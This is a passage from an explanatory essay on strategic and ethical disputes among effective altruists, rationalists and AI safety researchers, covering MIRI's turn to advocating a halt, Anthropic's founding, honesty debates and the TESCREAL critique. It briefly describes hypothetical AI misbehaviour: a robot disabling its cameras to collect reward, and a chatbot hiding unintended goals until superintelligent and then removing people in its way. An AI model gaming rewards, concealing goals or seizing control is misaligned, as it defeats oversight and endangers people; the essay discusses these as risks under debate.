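The authors replied that longtermism still matters a great deal here. Respondents who rated AI highly allocated almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did, and belief in the importance of the long-term future correlated strongly with prioritizing AI. But the authors use "longtermist" as a convenient label for a group of causes, and they warn that people may favour those causes because of how they treat evidence or small probabilities. In 2024, respondents who were comfortable with unlikely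 but high-impact projects tended to rate AI higher and poverty lower. Differences in the cause ratings may therefore reflect methods of reasoning as much as values.

A survey can reveal people's values only if it includes questions on which supporters of the same cause might disagree. For example, the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked voters on the EA Forum and a panel of 14 researchers, including Scott Alexander, whether they agreed that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI is more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement), the voters averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2. The panel's answers varied more on this statement than on any other.

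The panel was not typical of AI safety researchers. A reader pointed out that about five of its members worked mainly on animals or digital minds, and CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks. The forum's voters were also self-selected. Their answers may reflect practical doubts as well as moral disagreement, because the statement was about where extra work would do most good. Someone who fears astronomical suffering may still doubt that anyone knows how to prevent it. When CaML asked whether research on s-risks from AI was on track, only 3 of 73 voters agreed.

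## Where did they disagree on strategy and conduct?

Two people can both make AI risk their top priority and still work against each other. One may take a job at a company that builds advanced AI, hoping to make it safer, while the other campaigns for governments to shut down that company's research. Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later came to represent these two positions, argued about strategy in a meeting in October 2013, when both already thought that AI could be dangerous.

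### A small team to build the first Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute originally planned to build the AI itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had considered starting an AI industry. After co-founding the Institute in July 2000, he added a note that this might be unnecessary, because a private research team could design a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself. The Institute kept the idea of a small team when its aim changed from speed to safety. According to notes from February 2011 on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky was going to a conference at Google to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team.

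This plan depended on the forecast that an AI could improve itself very quickly. If so, whoever built the first such AI would determine humanity's future, and a safer design from a second team would come too late.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, wrote that the Institute needed people good enough at mathematics to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because they would have to invent a lot of new mathematics. They also had to be altruistic, unusually rational and able to keep secrets, since most of the work would be about how to build AI at all, and less careful people could misuse it. Anyone who left for Google or a hedge fund would take dangerous knowledge with them. Muehlhauser thought there might be almost no one on Earth who met every requirement. He proposed to find gifted mathematicians, teach them about rationality and AI risk, and try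 out the most committed for three months. He did not think it obvious that the Institute should host such a team, but expected the recruits to be useful either way.

One commenter asked who would catch the mistakes if the team had a single philosopher and everyone else did mathematics. The commenter also doubted that the best candidates would be altruists, because a highly rational person would be very unsure about morality.

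In a comment on Overcoming Bias, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted that making AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people who worked on safety without a concrete design for an AI would miss important things. Someone replied that there is no point in building powerful AI sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome.

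Both could be right. If making AI safe takes longer than building it, careful developers will be overtaken if they wait and will build something unsafe if they hurry. The remaining option is to slow everyone down, which MIRI did not make its main aim until 2023.

### Mathematics or machine learning?

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematical research. MIRI (2016) told effective altruists that it wanted to understand smarter-than-human systems more formally, so that other researchers would be better able to design systems aligned with human interests.

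The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes work by Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Jan Leike, an FHI research associate, on an old problem in game theory. Players who use Bayes' theorem to learn about each other must start by giving some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard to arrange when everyone's strategy depends on predictions about everyone else. The three presented a formal solution at an academic conference. This was progress for MIRI, since a LessWrong user had complained in 2011 that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research. But the solution describes ideal reasoners and doesn't show how to make an existing system safer.

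At the meeting in October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about this approach. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it", because he didn't expect civilisation to make AI safe without MIRI. Muehlhauser compared AI to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a structure that lets them guarantee certain behaviour. He expected the fastest route to advanced AI to be very different, probably a massive, clumsy combination of machine learning programs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add safety to such a system afterwards.

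Amodei described a vision system that Google might sell in 10 or 20 years, which people could put into planes and robots without understanding how it worked inside. He asked whether using it would already make an AI unsafe. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with such a component, as long as it only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about the parts of an AI that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself.

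They disagreed more about testing. Steinhardt did not want to rely entirely on formal proofs, and thought that a system prone to sudden, terrible decisions would hardly work in the first place. Yudkowsky answered that he would trust the next draw from a barrel after 1,000 good draws from it. But an AI that becomes superintelligent, he argued, is in a situation nobody has tested, so we can no longer infer much from its good record. He doubted that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance of success.

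Steinhardt also said that building safety in from the beginning takes less technical work than adding it later to systems that AI developers are building anyway, but that researchers must then persuade developers to start again in a different way.

Amodei and Steinhardt chose to work with ordinary machine learning. In 2016 they published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. Another robot, rewarded when it sees no mess, might disable its cameras. Researchers could study small versions of these failures right away, without first working out a theory of superintelligence.

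Christiano had started closer to MIRI. In 2013 he was developing a piece of mathematical logic that had come out of one of its workshops. He later worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop training from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of an AI's answers, and developers train the AI to give the kind people prefer.

This strategy works best if AI improves gradually, because researchers can then try a method on one generation of systems and correct it before the next arrives. Christiano thought gradual progress was likely, but in 2018 he gave a 30% probability to a sudden leap, according to Bensinger (2025) in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. The strategy also requires that people can judge an AI's answers.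 OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that humans won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

### Should people who fear AI build it?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. In 2021 Amodei and several former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic. According to the Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), an article from The Economist, effective altruists helped start both companies because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control AI's development. The article adds that the new companies increased competition and so probably sped up AI progress.

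An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects compete. Suppose that reckless companies will build superhuman AI if nobody else does, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A careful company that joins the race has a one in three chance of winning, and its AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it joins, the overall risk falls from 30% to about 23% (⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 30%). But joining also speeds up the race, which gives every company less time for safety. If this adds more than about seven percentage points to everyone's risk, the careful company has made things worse. Two people who want the same outcome can therefore disagree about Anthropic, because nobody knows how much its founders sped up the race or how much safer its AI is.

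The warnings attracted people to the work. Transformer's *Book Review* calls Yudkowsky's account of AI's power both alarming and "intoxicating", and mentions OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

People who joined the companies also had practical reasons. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Training such a model took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, far more than a university could afford. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that the company had allowed research with no commercial use, but suspected that such research had become harder to do.

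The same article describes what researchers gave up. From around 2022 OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. The article also accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", by which it means warning that AI could be catastrophic and then presenting their own company as the one that must build it first. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of the safety research outside the companies.)

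Some researchers avoided the choice by working at non-profits such as Redwood Research, though these also have some ties to the companies. METR, which tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers had worked at leading AI companies.

### MIRI turns to stopping AI

MIRI moved in the opposite direction. After 2017 it put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy research programme, and in December 2020 its leaders announced that this had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". His post opened with the claim that humanity obviously isn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three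 Unsettled Questions*).

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) that MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree to this yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose a halt later. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, gave the objective as "Shut it Down".

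MIRI had once argued that a restrictive treaty would be difficult to enforce, given how much countries could gain from AI. Bourgon said it changed course because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, in which he demanded an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

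MIRI's ultimate aims did not change. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and let those smarter people work out how to align AI. Someone at Anthropic could share this hope for the distant future and disagree only about how to achieve it.

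Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new strategy. In a note to Bourgon's post, a colleague, Lisa, argued that MIRI was better at research than at publicity. She thought influencing company decision makers and building scientific agreement about the risks was more promising than hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published their case for a halt as a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training an AI with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception and join monasteries. In the same way, they argue, a company might train a chatbot to keep users talking and end up with an AI that has goals nobody intended. The chatbot would talk to people while it was weak, because the company rewarded it for that,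 but once it was superintelligent it would pursue its own goals and remove anyone in its way.

Even sympathetic reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagreed about how certain its conclusion is. In *Book Review*, a LessWrong post, the reviewer would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and thought it didn't fully explain some of its premises.

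In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, put the chance of AI turning catastrophically against humanity at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%. He estimated MIRI's figure at 95 to 99%. The first group wants to keep AI companies honest, learn how AI systems form goals and help responsible companies such as Anthropic stay in the race. Alexander wrote that MIRI sees these measures as inadequate, like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

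Alexander noticed that each camp also believed its own message was better publicity. The moderates expected governments, companies and universities to listen to calm, cautious people. MIRI expected the public to be tired of careful phrasing and ready to respond to a clear warning. This is another disagreement about forecasts, which later events could help settle.

MacAskill criticised the book on Twitter, writing that a ban was "extremely unlikely to happen", could let developers who were behind catch up if governments handled it badly, and distracted people from more practical measures. He also thought the book neglected the period in which AI is roughly as capable as people, when humans could use one generation of AI to help align the next, slightly stronger one, and so on.

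Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that this required several optimistic assumptions: that alignment is fairly easy, that progress stays gradual, and that even the least careful company behaves responsibly or is stopped by the others. He thought it hard to be more than 90% confident in all of this together, and said that nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. Gradual progress did not reassure him much either, and he compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

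Bensinger had also described MacAskill as more or less asking governments to sit back and let companies race. Other people in AI safety told Bensinger that this was wrong, and MacAskill confirmed that it was. MacAskill and several others in the field broadly agreed that the risk of an AI takeover was somewhere between 1% and 40%. MacAskill was more optimistic than the others, and had put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%. He preferred an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that included ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He was unsure whether faster or slower progress was better at that point, but leaned slightly towards faster, partly because society would then wake up to the problem sooner and have more time to prepare.

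MacAskill worried that uncompromising messages could do harm. He had tried to persuade a very rich person, who took the risk of an AI takeover seriously, to start funding AI safety. This person could have doubled philanthropic spending on it, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's *Time* article was largely to blame. This is a single anecdote, and MacAskill was agnostic about whether the book's message did more good than harm.

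By the end of the exchange, Bensinger thought he and MacAskill probably agreed about most of what mattered for policy, such as monitoring the computing power that companies use and keeping open the option of a halt. He thought it mattered less whether the risk was nearer 20% or 95%.

It matters more on some moral views than on others. Suppose that a 20-year halt would cut the risk of extinction in half. By Bostrom's 2003 argument, a utilitarian who counts all future people should welcome the halt even if they put the risk at only 5%. But someone who counts only people alive today also has to consider those who would die while waiting:

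| | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by halving the risk to 8 billion people | 200 million | 3.8 billion |
| Deaths during a 20-year halt, at 150,000 a day | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |

On the very generous assumption that AI could have prevented all of those deaths, the halt does net harm at 5% and net good at 95%. MacAskill is a longtermist, so the length of a delay is very unlikely to be his main objection. He and MIRI disagree mostly about whether governments would agree to a halt, what would happen if they carried it out badly, and how much safety research can achieve without one.

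The two camps have since moved somewhat closer on how fast AI should be developed. The Economist's October 2026 article reports that leading effective altruists want to slow AI development, although they think AI may be hugely beneficial. It also reports that on 28 September OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model because it had seemed too dangerous in testing. MIRI, however, wants companies to stop building stronger AI, not just slow down.

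### Rationality for its own sake?

The disputes about conduct came more from differences in values. One concerned CFAR, which had taken no official position on how people should use the reasoning skills they learned at its workshops. In December 2016 its president, Anna Salamon, announced that it would focus on people working to reduce existential risk, and on AI safety in particular.

Salamon (2016) argued in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that AI safety needed better collective thinking more than it needed more supporters, and that people who repeated that AI was dangerous without understanding why would not help much. CFAR would therefore teach AI researchers, effective altruists choosing careers and people fascinated by rationality itself. It would also continue its public workshops, partly because it valued an independent rationalist community and partly because it needed the income.

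Several readers were unhappy. One donor planned to stop giving, and predicted that CFAR would be tempted to find and teach only the reasoning methods that made AI risk look most important. A former student had attended a workshop partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, and was embarrassed by AI safety's public image. Another reader thought AI safety was important, but feared that students would feel pressure to accept the community's view instead of forming their own. This reader would have preferred a new organisation for AI safety, as when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell.

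A student could learn everything CFAR teaches, think hard about AI and conclude that it isn't dangerous. That would be a success if CFAR's purpose is to teach good reasoning. But if its purpose is to reduce the risk from AI, it would have spent money on someone who won't help, unless the student is right and spares others unnecessary work.

Salamon wanted CFAR to serve both purposes. When Zolayvar (2016) posted a short statement that CFAR had given up its neutrality between causes, Salamon replied that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". She admitted that she hadn't yet found a clear way to put this. She may have meant that people reason badly when they already know which conclusion they are supposed to reach, so an organisation that wants good work on AI has to let them follow the evidence.

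### Honesty and growth

A month later, in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, Sarah Constantin (2017), another writer in the rationalist community, accused effective altruists of caring too little about the truth. She argued that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible always has an excuse to deceive, since a more popular movement can do more good. A movement that did no good could use the same excuse.

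Her evidence was mainly a handful of comments by prominent effective altruists:

- Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wanted people to show critical posts to an organisation before publishing them, and to hold criticism to a higher standard because readers remember it even after someone has refuted it.
- Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, compared the Giving What We Can pledge to marriage vows, which people sometimes break when staying married would do too much harm. He preferred a looser interpretation because more people would then sign.
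- Anthis, then called Jacy Reese, defended an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators of how many people give up meat after reading a leaflet. He called the evidence weak and planned to improve the estimate.

Constantin thought the leaflet evidence was worse than weak. In one study, which had no comparison group, one student out of 486 became vegetarian. In a second, by Animal Charity Evaluators itself, students who received leaflets ate no less meat, eggs and dairy than those who didn't. She also described a scandal involving Intentional Insights, which presented itself as an effective altruist organisation. It had paid for online praise and claimed connections with other groups that it did not have, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had publicly disowned it.

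Todd replied that he welcomed criticism and that 80,000 Hours kept a public list of its mistakes. He wanted critics to check their facts with an organisation, as GiveWell does with the charities it reviews, but did not think they needed permission. In *Response to Criticism*, Constantin (2017) accepted that she had exaggerated his position and that "lying" was the wrong word, since none of the comments she quoted was a lie. But she stood by her reading of Wiblin. She argued that if people can always stop, and so shouldn't hesitate to make a lifelong promise, it isn't much of a promise.

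Other replies suggest that Constantin had found a real disagreement. Holly Elmore, another effective altruist, asked readers to suppose that persuading "easy marks" to pledge would save more lives than treating people respectfully, and asked how many lives the extra respect was worth. One commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *EA has a lying problem* wrote that keeping the movement alive might justify some compromises. Hoffman supported Constantin in *Between honesty and perjury*, arguing that people need reliable information to get anything done in the long run. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, agreed with her main points but thought her essay lacked the cooperative spirit it recommended. Another commenter pointed out that people had challenged all of her examples at the time, often from inside the movement, which is some evidence that effective altruists did care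 about accuracy.

Constantin acknowledged that her values differed from those of many effective altruists. She believed that people should be ethical because it makes their own lives better, and that respecting other people's consent is required while giving to charity is optional. Elmore's question would not persuade someone with these values, because they would not trade respect for any number of lives.

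She also offered an argument for people who do make such trades. If everyone exaggerates the value of the project they think best, and encourages others to do the same, a popular mistake can attract most of the money before anyone notices. Utilitarians who criticise one another openly will find their errors sooner. A utilitarian who accepts this has a strong reason to be honest, but that reason depends on a prediction about the effects of dishonesty.

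Effective altruists also have to decide how much to emphasise their stranger ideas. MacAskill said in a 2022 interview that his first book, *Doing Good Better*, differed significantly from the most accurate account he could have given of what he and his colleagues thought, partly because of what the publisher wanted. Wiblin, who interviewed him, remarked that the book had played down longtermism. Leaving something out of an introductory book is much milder than anything Intentional Insights did, but readers who joined the movement because of the book may have been surprised by what its leaders considered most important.

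Rationalists were generally more willing to accept a bad reputation so that they could discuss anything. In 2024 this caused a quarrel over Manifest, a conference held at a Berkeley venue that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong. Critics objected that some attendees held racist views. One effective altruist thought the rationalists were too tolerant of racism and sexism, and often not very rational, but still wanted effective altruists to reason carefully. This objection was partly to the racism and sexism themselves, so better publicity would not have answered it.

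## Is it accurate to call them one ideology?

People who share an ideology can quarrel bitterly over strategy and conduct, as socialists have for more than a century. So the disputes about CFAR, honesty and a halt to AI don't prove that the three groups had separate ideologies. Two teams of academic critics concluded in 2024 that the groups belong together. Members have long argued about whether effective altruism is an ideology, and in 2026 US officials began to denounce it as one.

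### An epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the more cautious case in the journal *First Monday*, arguing that overlapping groups drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Sociologists use "epistemic community" to mean a network of people who produce knowledge together. Ahmed and colleagues define it as one with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production", so their claim covers values as well as methods.

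Princeton CITP, the research centre where Ahmed presented the work while it was in progress, lists the four sites that the researchers studied:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of AI progress;
- research on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

The paper opens with an imagined student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. In this way the community recruits people, trains them and gives them an audience for their own work.

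This is good evidence of shared methods and institutions, and it matches what sympathetic observers report. Transformer describes researchers who built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside the universities.

It is weaker evidence of shared values. Someone who enters a forecasting contest accepts that it makes sense to put probabilities on future events, but may want almost anything from the future. Bostrom and Tomasik could read the same forum and use the same forecasts, although Bostrom hoped that humanity would settle space and Tomasik feared it. Members of this community do share the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe. If that counts as "shared values", the claim is true, but we learn little from it about what they want for its own sake.

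The choice of four sites also determines who appears in the study. Someone who signed Giving What We Can's pledge, gives a tenth of their salary to a malaria charity and never reads about AI would not show up at most of them. The conclusion is about people who work on AI safety or are moving towards it, and we can't extend it to effective altruists in general.

Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the groups "have merged", which implies that they were once more separate. They emphasized 2022, when the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, promised large sums to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Their account is therefore compatible with an earlier period in which GiveWell and the Singularity Institute had little in common.

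### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a much bolder claim in the same journal. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist community for years before turning against it. They grouped seven ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. The last four letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and the first four stand for older ideologies:

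- *Transhumanism:* people should use technology to radically enhance themselves.
- *Extropianism:* the first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished in the early 1990s. Yudkowsky came out of its mailing list.
- *Singularitarianism:* transhumanism with special emphasis on the singularity.
- *Cosmism:* people should go on to settle space and re-engineer the universe itself.

The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two, Torres explained that they kept having to list the affiliations of the people they were writing about. Bostrom was the clearest example of someone with many affiliations. He took part in the extropian movement, expected a singularity, knew the leading modern cosmist, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective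 Altruism. Torres came to see transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as the "galaxy brain" on top.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in AI, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They gave four reasons for treating the seven ideologies together.

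One argument for calling them a single ideology is common ancestry. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century and that the other ideologies are closely connected with it. It therefore traces much of the drive to build human-level AI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". This ancestry is accurate for the Singularity Institute, which grew out of transhumanist mailing lists. It is a poor fit for GiveWell, whose founders were colleagues in finance looking for data on charities, and for the Oxford group, which started from Singer's argument about famine. Even where the ancestry is real, it doesn't show what people believe now, since someone can learn about AI risk from a transhumanist without wanting to be enhanced.

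Gebru and Torres also argued that the bundle resembles a religion, because its members expect either paradise or the end of the world. Torres distinguished "accelerationists", who think AI will probably go well, from "doomers" such as Yudkowsky. In Torres's account, the two camps hope for much the same future, with digital minds spread across space, but disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. That describes Yudkowsky and Bostrom fairly well. But a donor who buys bednets doesn't need any view about digital minds, and Tomasik, who thought hard about them, believed that spreading them through space would probably cause more suffering than it prevented.

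Their most serious charge is that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people are widespread in these communities. They pointed to a preoccupation with IQ and to leading members who cited Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. Torres added that Singer had co-written a book defending infanticide for some disabled babies. These examples show that prominent people held or tolerated such views, but not how common the views are, because Torres set out to catalogue "some of the more egregious and shocking instances". Effective altruists were among those who objected to the racist views of some attendees at the Manifest conference.

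The remaining reason is influence. Gebru and Torres listed billionaires who subscribe to some of these ideologies or to their vision of the future, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the investor Marc Andreessen, and estimated that together they had put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Their wealth helps explain why these ideas spread so fast, but some people on the list oppose each other. Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI will have blood on their hands, while Tallinn was an early supporter of the institute that now wants to stop AI.

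### What all seven have in common

Gebru and Torres had some trouble saying which belief unites the bundle. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that transhumanism runs through the first half of the acronym but that the "REAL" half does not have to be transhumanist. She suggested that the common element was a utilitarian urge to maximise something. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

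If the seven ideologies are grouped by family resemblance, no single belief is required for membership. Extropians share one feature with singularitarians, who share another with rationalists, and so on along the chain. Historians often group ideas this way, and there is nothing wrong with it, but we can't infer from the grouping that a person at one end of the chain believes what people at the other end believe.

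Torres sometimes made this inference. To illustrate how rationalists think, Torres cited Yudkowsky's thought experiment about choosing between torture and dust specks (which Torres remembered as eyelashes), and said that anyone who is really rational, in the rationalists' sense, will choose the torture. Most of the LessWrong readers surveyed in 2012 did not choose it.

Gebru had a better example of a shared way of thinking. More than ten years earlier, someone back from an effective altruism conference had told her that people must work on AI even if the chance of disaster was minute, because so many future lives were at stake. She found this ridiculous. Karnofsky kept hearing the same argument from MIRI's supporters, so it was fairly common, even though he and Yudkowsky both rejected it.

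Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone trying to build human-level AI holds these worldviews. Their main claim is that the ideologies drive the race to build it. This could be true even if most rationalists and effective altruists accepted only one or two of the seven, as long as the people with money and technical skill accepted more. Critics who use the acronym to describe what an ordinary effective altruist believes are making a stronger claim than Gebru and Torres defended.

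### Replies to Gebru and Torres

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied from the left. They shared some of the criticisms, especially of Silicon Valley's elites, but called the TESCREAL theory a conspiracy framework that links people who merely think about the future. Their main historical argument was that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres had ignored. They also worried that wholesale condemnation would discourage the left from thinking about new technology when it most needed to. They still argued against the acronym in November 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?*

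The charge of conspiracy goes too far. Gebru and Torres relied largely on published writings and known donations, and their argument does not require a secret plot. One reader of the reply pointed out that all the labels except cosmism fit Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and asked why grouping people in an unflattering way should count as a conspiracy theory. The point about progressive wings is harder to answer. If transhumanists include socialists who want enhancement to be free for everyone, then transhumanism does not determine a person's politics, and anyone who links transhumanists to the discriminatory attitudes of early eugenicists has to show that link person by person.

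Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepted more of the theory. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree about very little, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard the two parties argue would notice how much they agree on, including elections, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law. Similarly, an outsider can understand arguments about AI better after learning which assumptions both sides share.

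Brennan objected that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists accept some arguments and stop before others, which they call "getting off the crazy train". One may worry about AI but deny that a huge population with poor lives could be better than a small one with good lives. Another may work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Brennan admitted that people find it hard to explain why they got off where they did. This is awkward for a movement that prizes consistency, but it is also evidence that its members don't accept a single creed whole.

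Brennan then argued that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Even that risk would give longtermists reason to consider grounding the world's aircraft for a time, and the only reason they don't campaign for this is that they think other dangers are greater. Brennan concluded that philosophy hardly matters to the dispute. That is too strong, since effective altruists who rated AI highly in 2024 also gave far more to longtermist causes than others did. But Torres's position supports Brennan to some extent. Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so largely agrees with Yudkowsky about what governments should do now. That agreement does not show that the two share an ideology.

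### A question or an ideology?

Effective altruists had been arguing over a version of this for a decade. Helen Toner's *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, which was online by the end of 2014, starts by comparing effective altruism with other movements. Feminists say that men and women should be equal, and libertarians say that government should play a small role in people's lives. Toner argued that effective altruism is only a question: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?"

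Toner therefore saw causes such as global poverty or animal welfare as best guesses, which members should drop if better ones turned up. If a newcomer thought another cause was more important, Toner believed members should honestly hope to be persuaded. Toner even advised against the phrase "effective altruist", because "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a boast about one's own success.

A reader replied that the question comes with a method: counting everyone roughly equally, comparing all the options with an open mind, being humble about one's conclusions and using evidence. Toner agreed and said any rewritten version would include these principles. Toner had meant to change how people felt about the movement, not to define it formally. So even the best-known defence of the "question" view allows for some shared beliefs about how to answer the question.

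In 2019 James Fodor replied on the EA Forum that effective altruism is an ideology, meaning a set of beliefs and perspectives that leads people to favour certain questions, certain theories for answering them, and therefore certain answers. Asking how to do the most good already assumes that we can compare very different causes, and that our historical ties to the people we might help don't matter much. A Marxist might instead ask which social systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them, and someone who thinks in terms of duties might ask what we owe to the very poor.

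Fodor's best argument took the usual case for AI safety and applied it elsewhere. The case has three parts: many experts take the danger seriously, the harm could be enormous, and few people work on it. Fodor then made a parallel case for the philosophy of religion:

1. A sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God.
2. According to many religions, people with the wrong beliefs or practices will suffer for eternity, or at least for a very long time.
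3. Religious institutions are rich, but hardly anyone spends time or money on a systematic comparison of the evidence for different religions.
4. So the expected value of such research is very high.

Fodor made similar cases for replacing global capitalism and for studying the depletion of natural resources. A search of the EA Forum for "resource depletion" found nothing. Fodor complained that effective altruists had never carefully compared these causes with AI safety, and had chosen to focus on new technologies because of assumptions they rarely discussed. Fodor did not claim that any of these causes was better than AI safety.

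Fodor listed five such assumptions. On this account, effective altruists believe that only the natural world matters, take a broadly utilitarian view of morality, and think about rational behaviour in terms of Bayes' theorem and game theory. They also like to use abstract models to solve problems, and they expect technology to change the world more than political reform will.

Some readers thought Fodor had overlooked things, such as an 80,000 Hours podcast about alternatives to capitalism and a group for effective environmentalists with hundreds of members. One reader who argued against AI safety reported "quite some social disapproval" for it. Another replied that a critical post by the same person had 28 points, which would be unlikely in a movement that punished dissent. The reader who conceded most took Toner's essay as a description of what the movement should aspire to. *Learning from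 non-EAs who seek to do good* (2022), written after a year of close contact with effective altruists, likewise found that effective altruism was mostly a community based around an ideology, though many members wished it were a question.

Fodor was right under this definition of ideology, but the definition is broad enough to include economics, since economists also favour certain questions, theories and answers. The three groups had *one* ideology only if the five assumptions fit them equally well, and they don't. Bayesian reasoning was the rationalists' speciality. GiveWell's founders distrusted abstract models and looked for randomised trials, and the bednets they recommended are not a disruptive technology. Fodor mainly described the large organisations of 2019, such as 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the description fits them much better than it fits GiveWell's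 early donors.

### A tribe without a creed

Scott Alexander's *The Ideology Is Not The Movement* (2016) offered another explanation for why such different people seem to belong together. Alexander began with a 1950s experiment in which researchers split 22 similar boys at a summer camp into two groups. The groups became hostile almost as soon as they learned of each other. They invented names, stole each other's flags and convinced themselves that they differed in character. Alexander concluded that people form tribes very easily and explain the differences afterwards.

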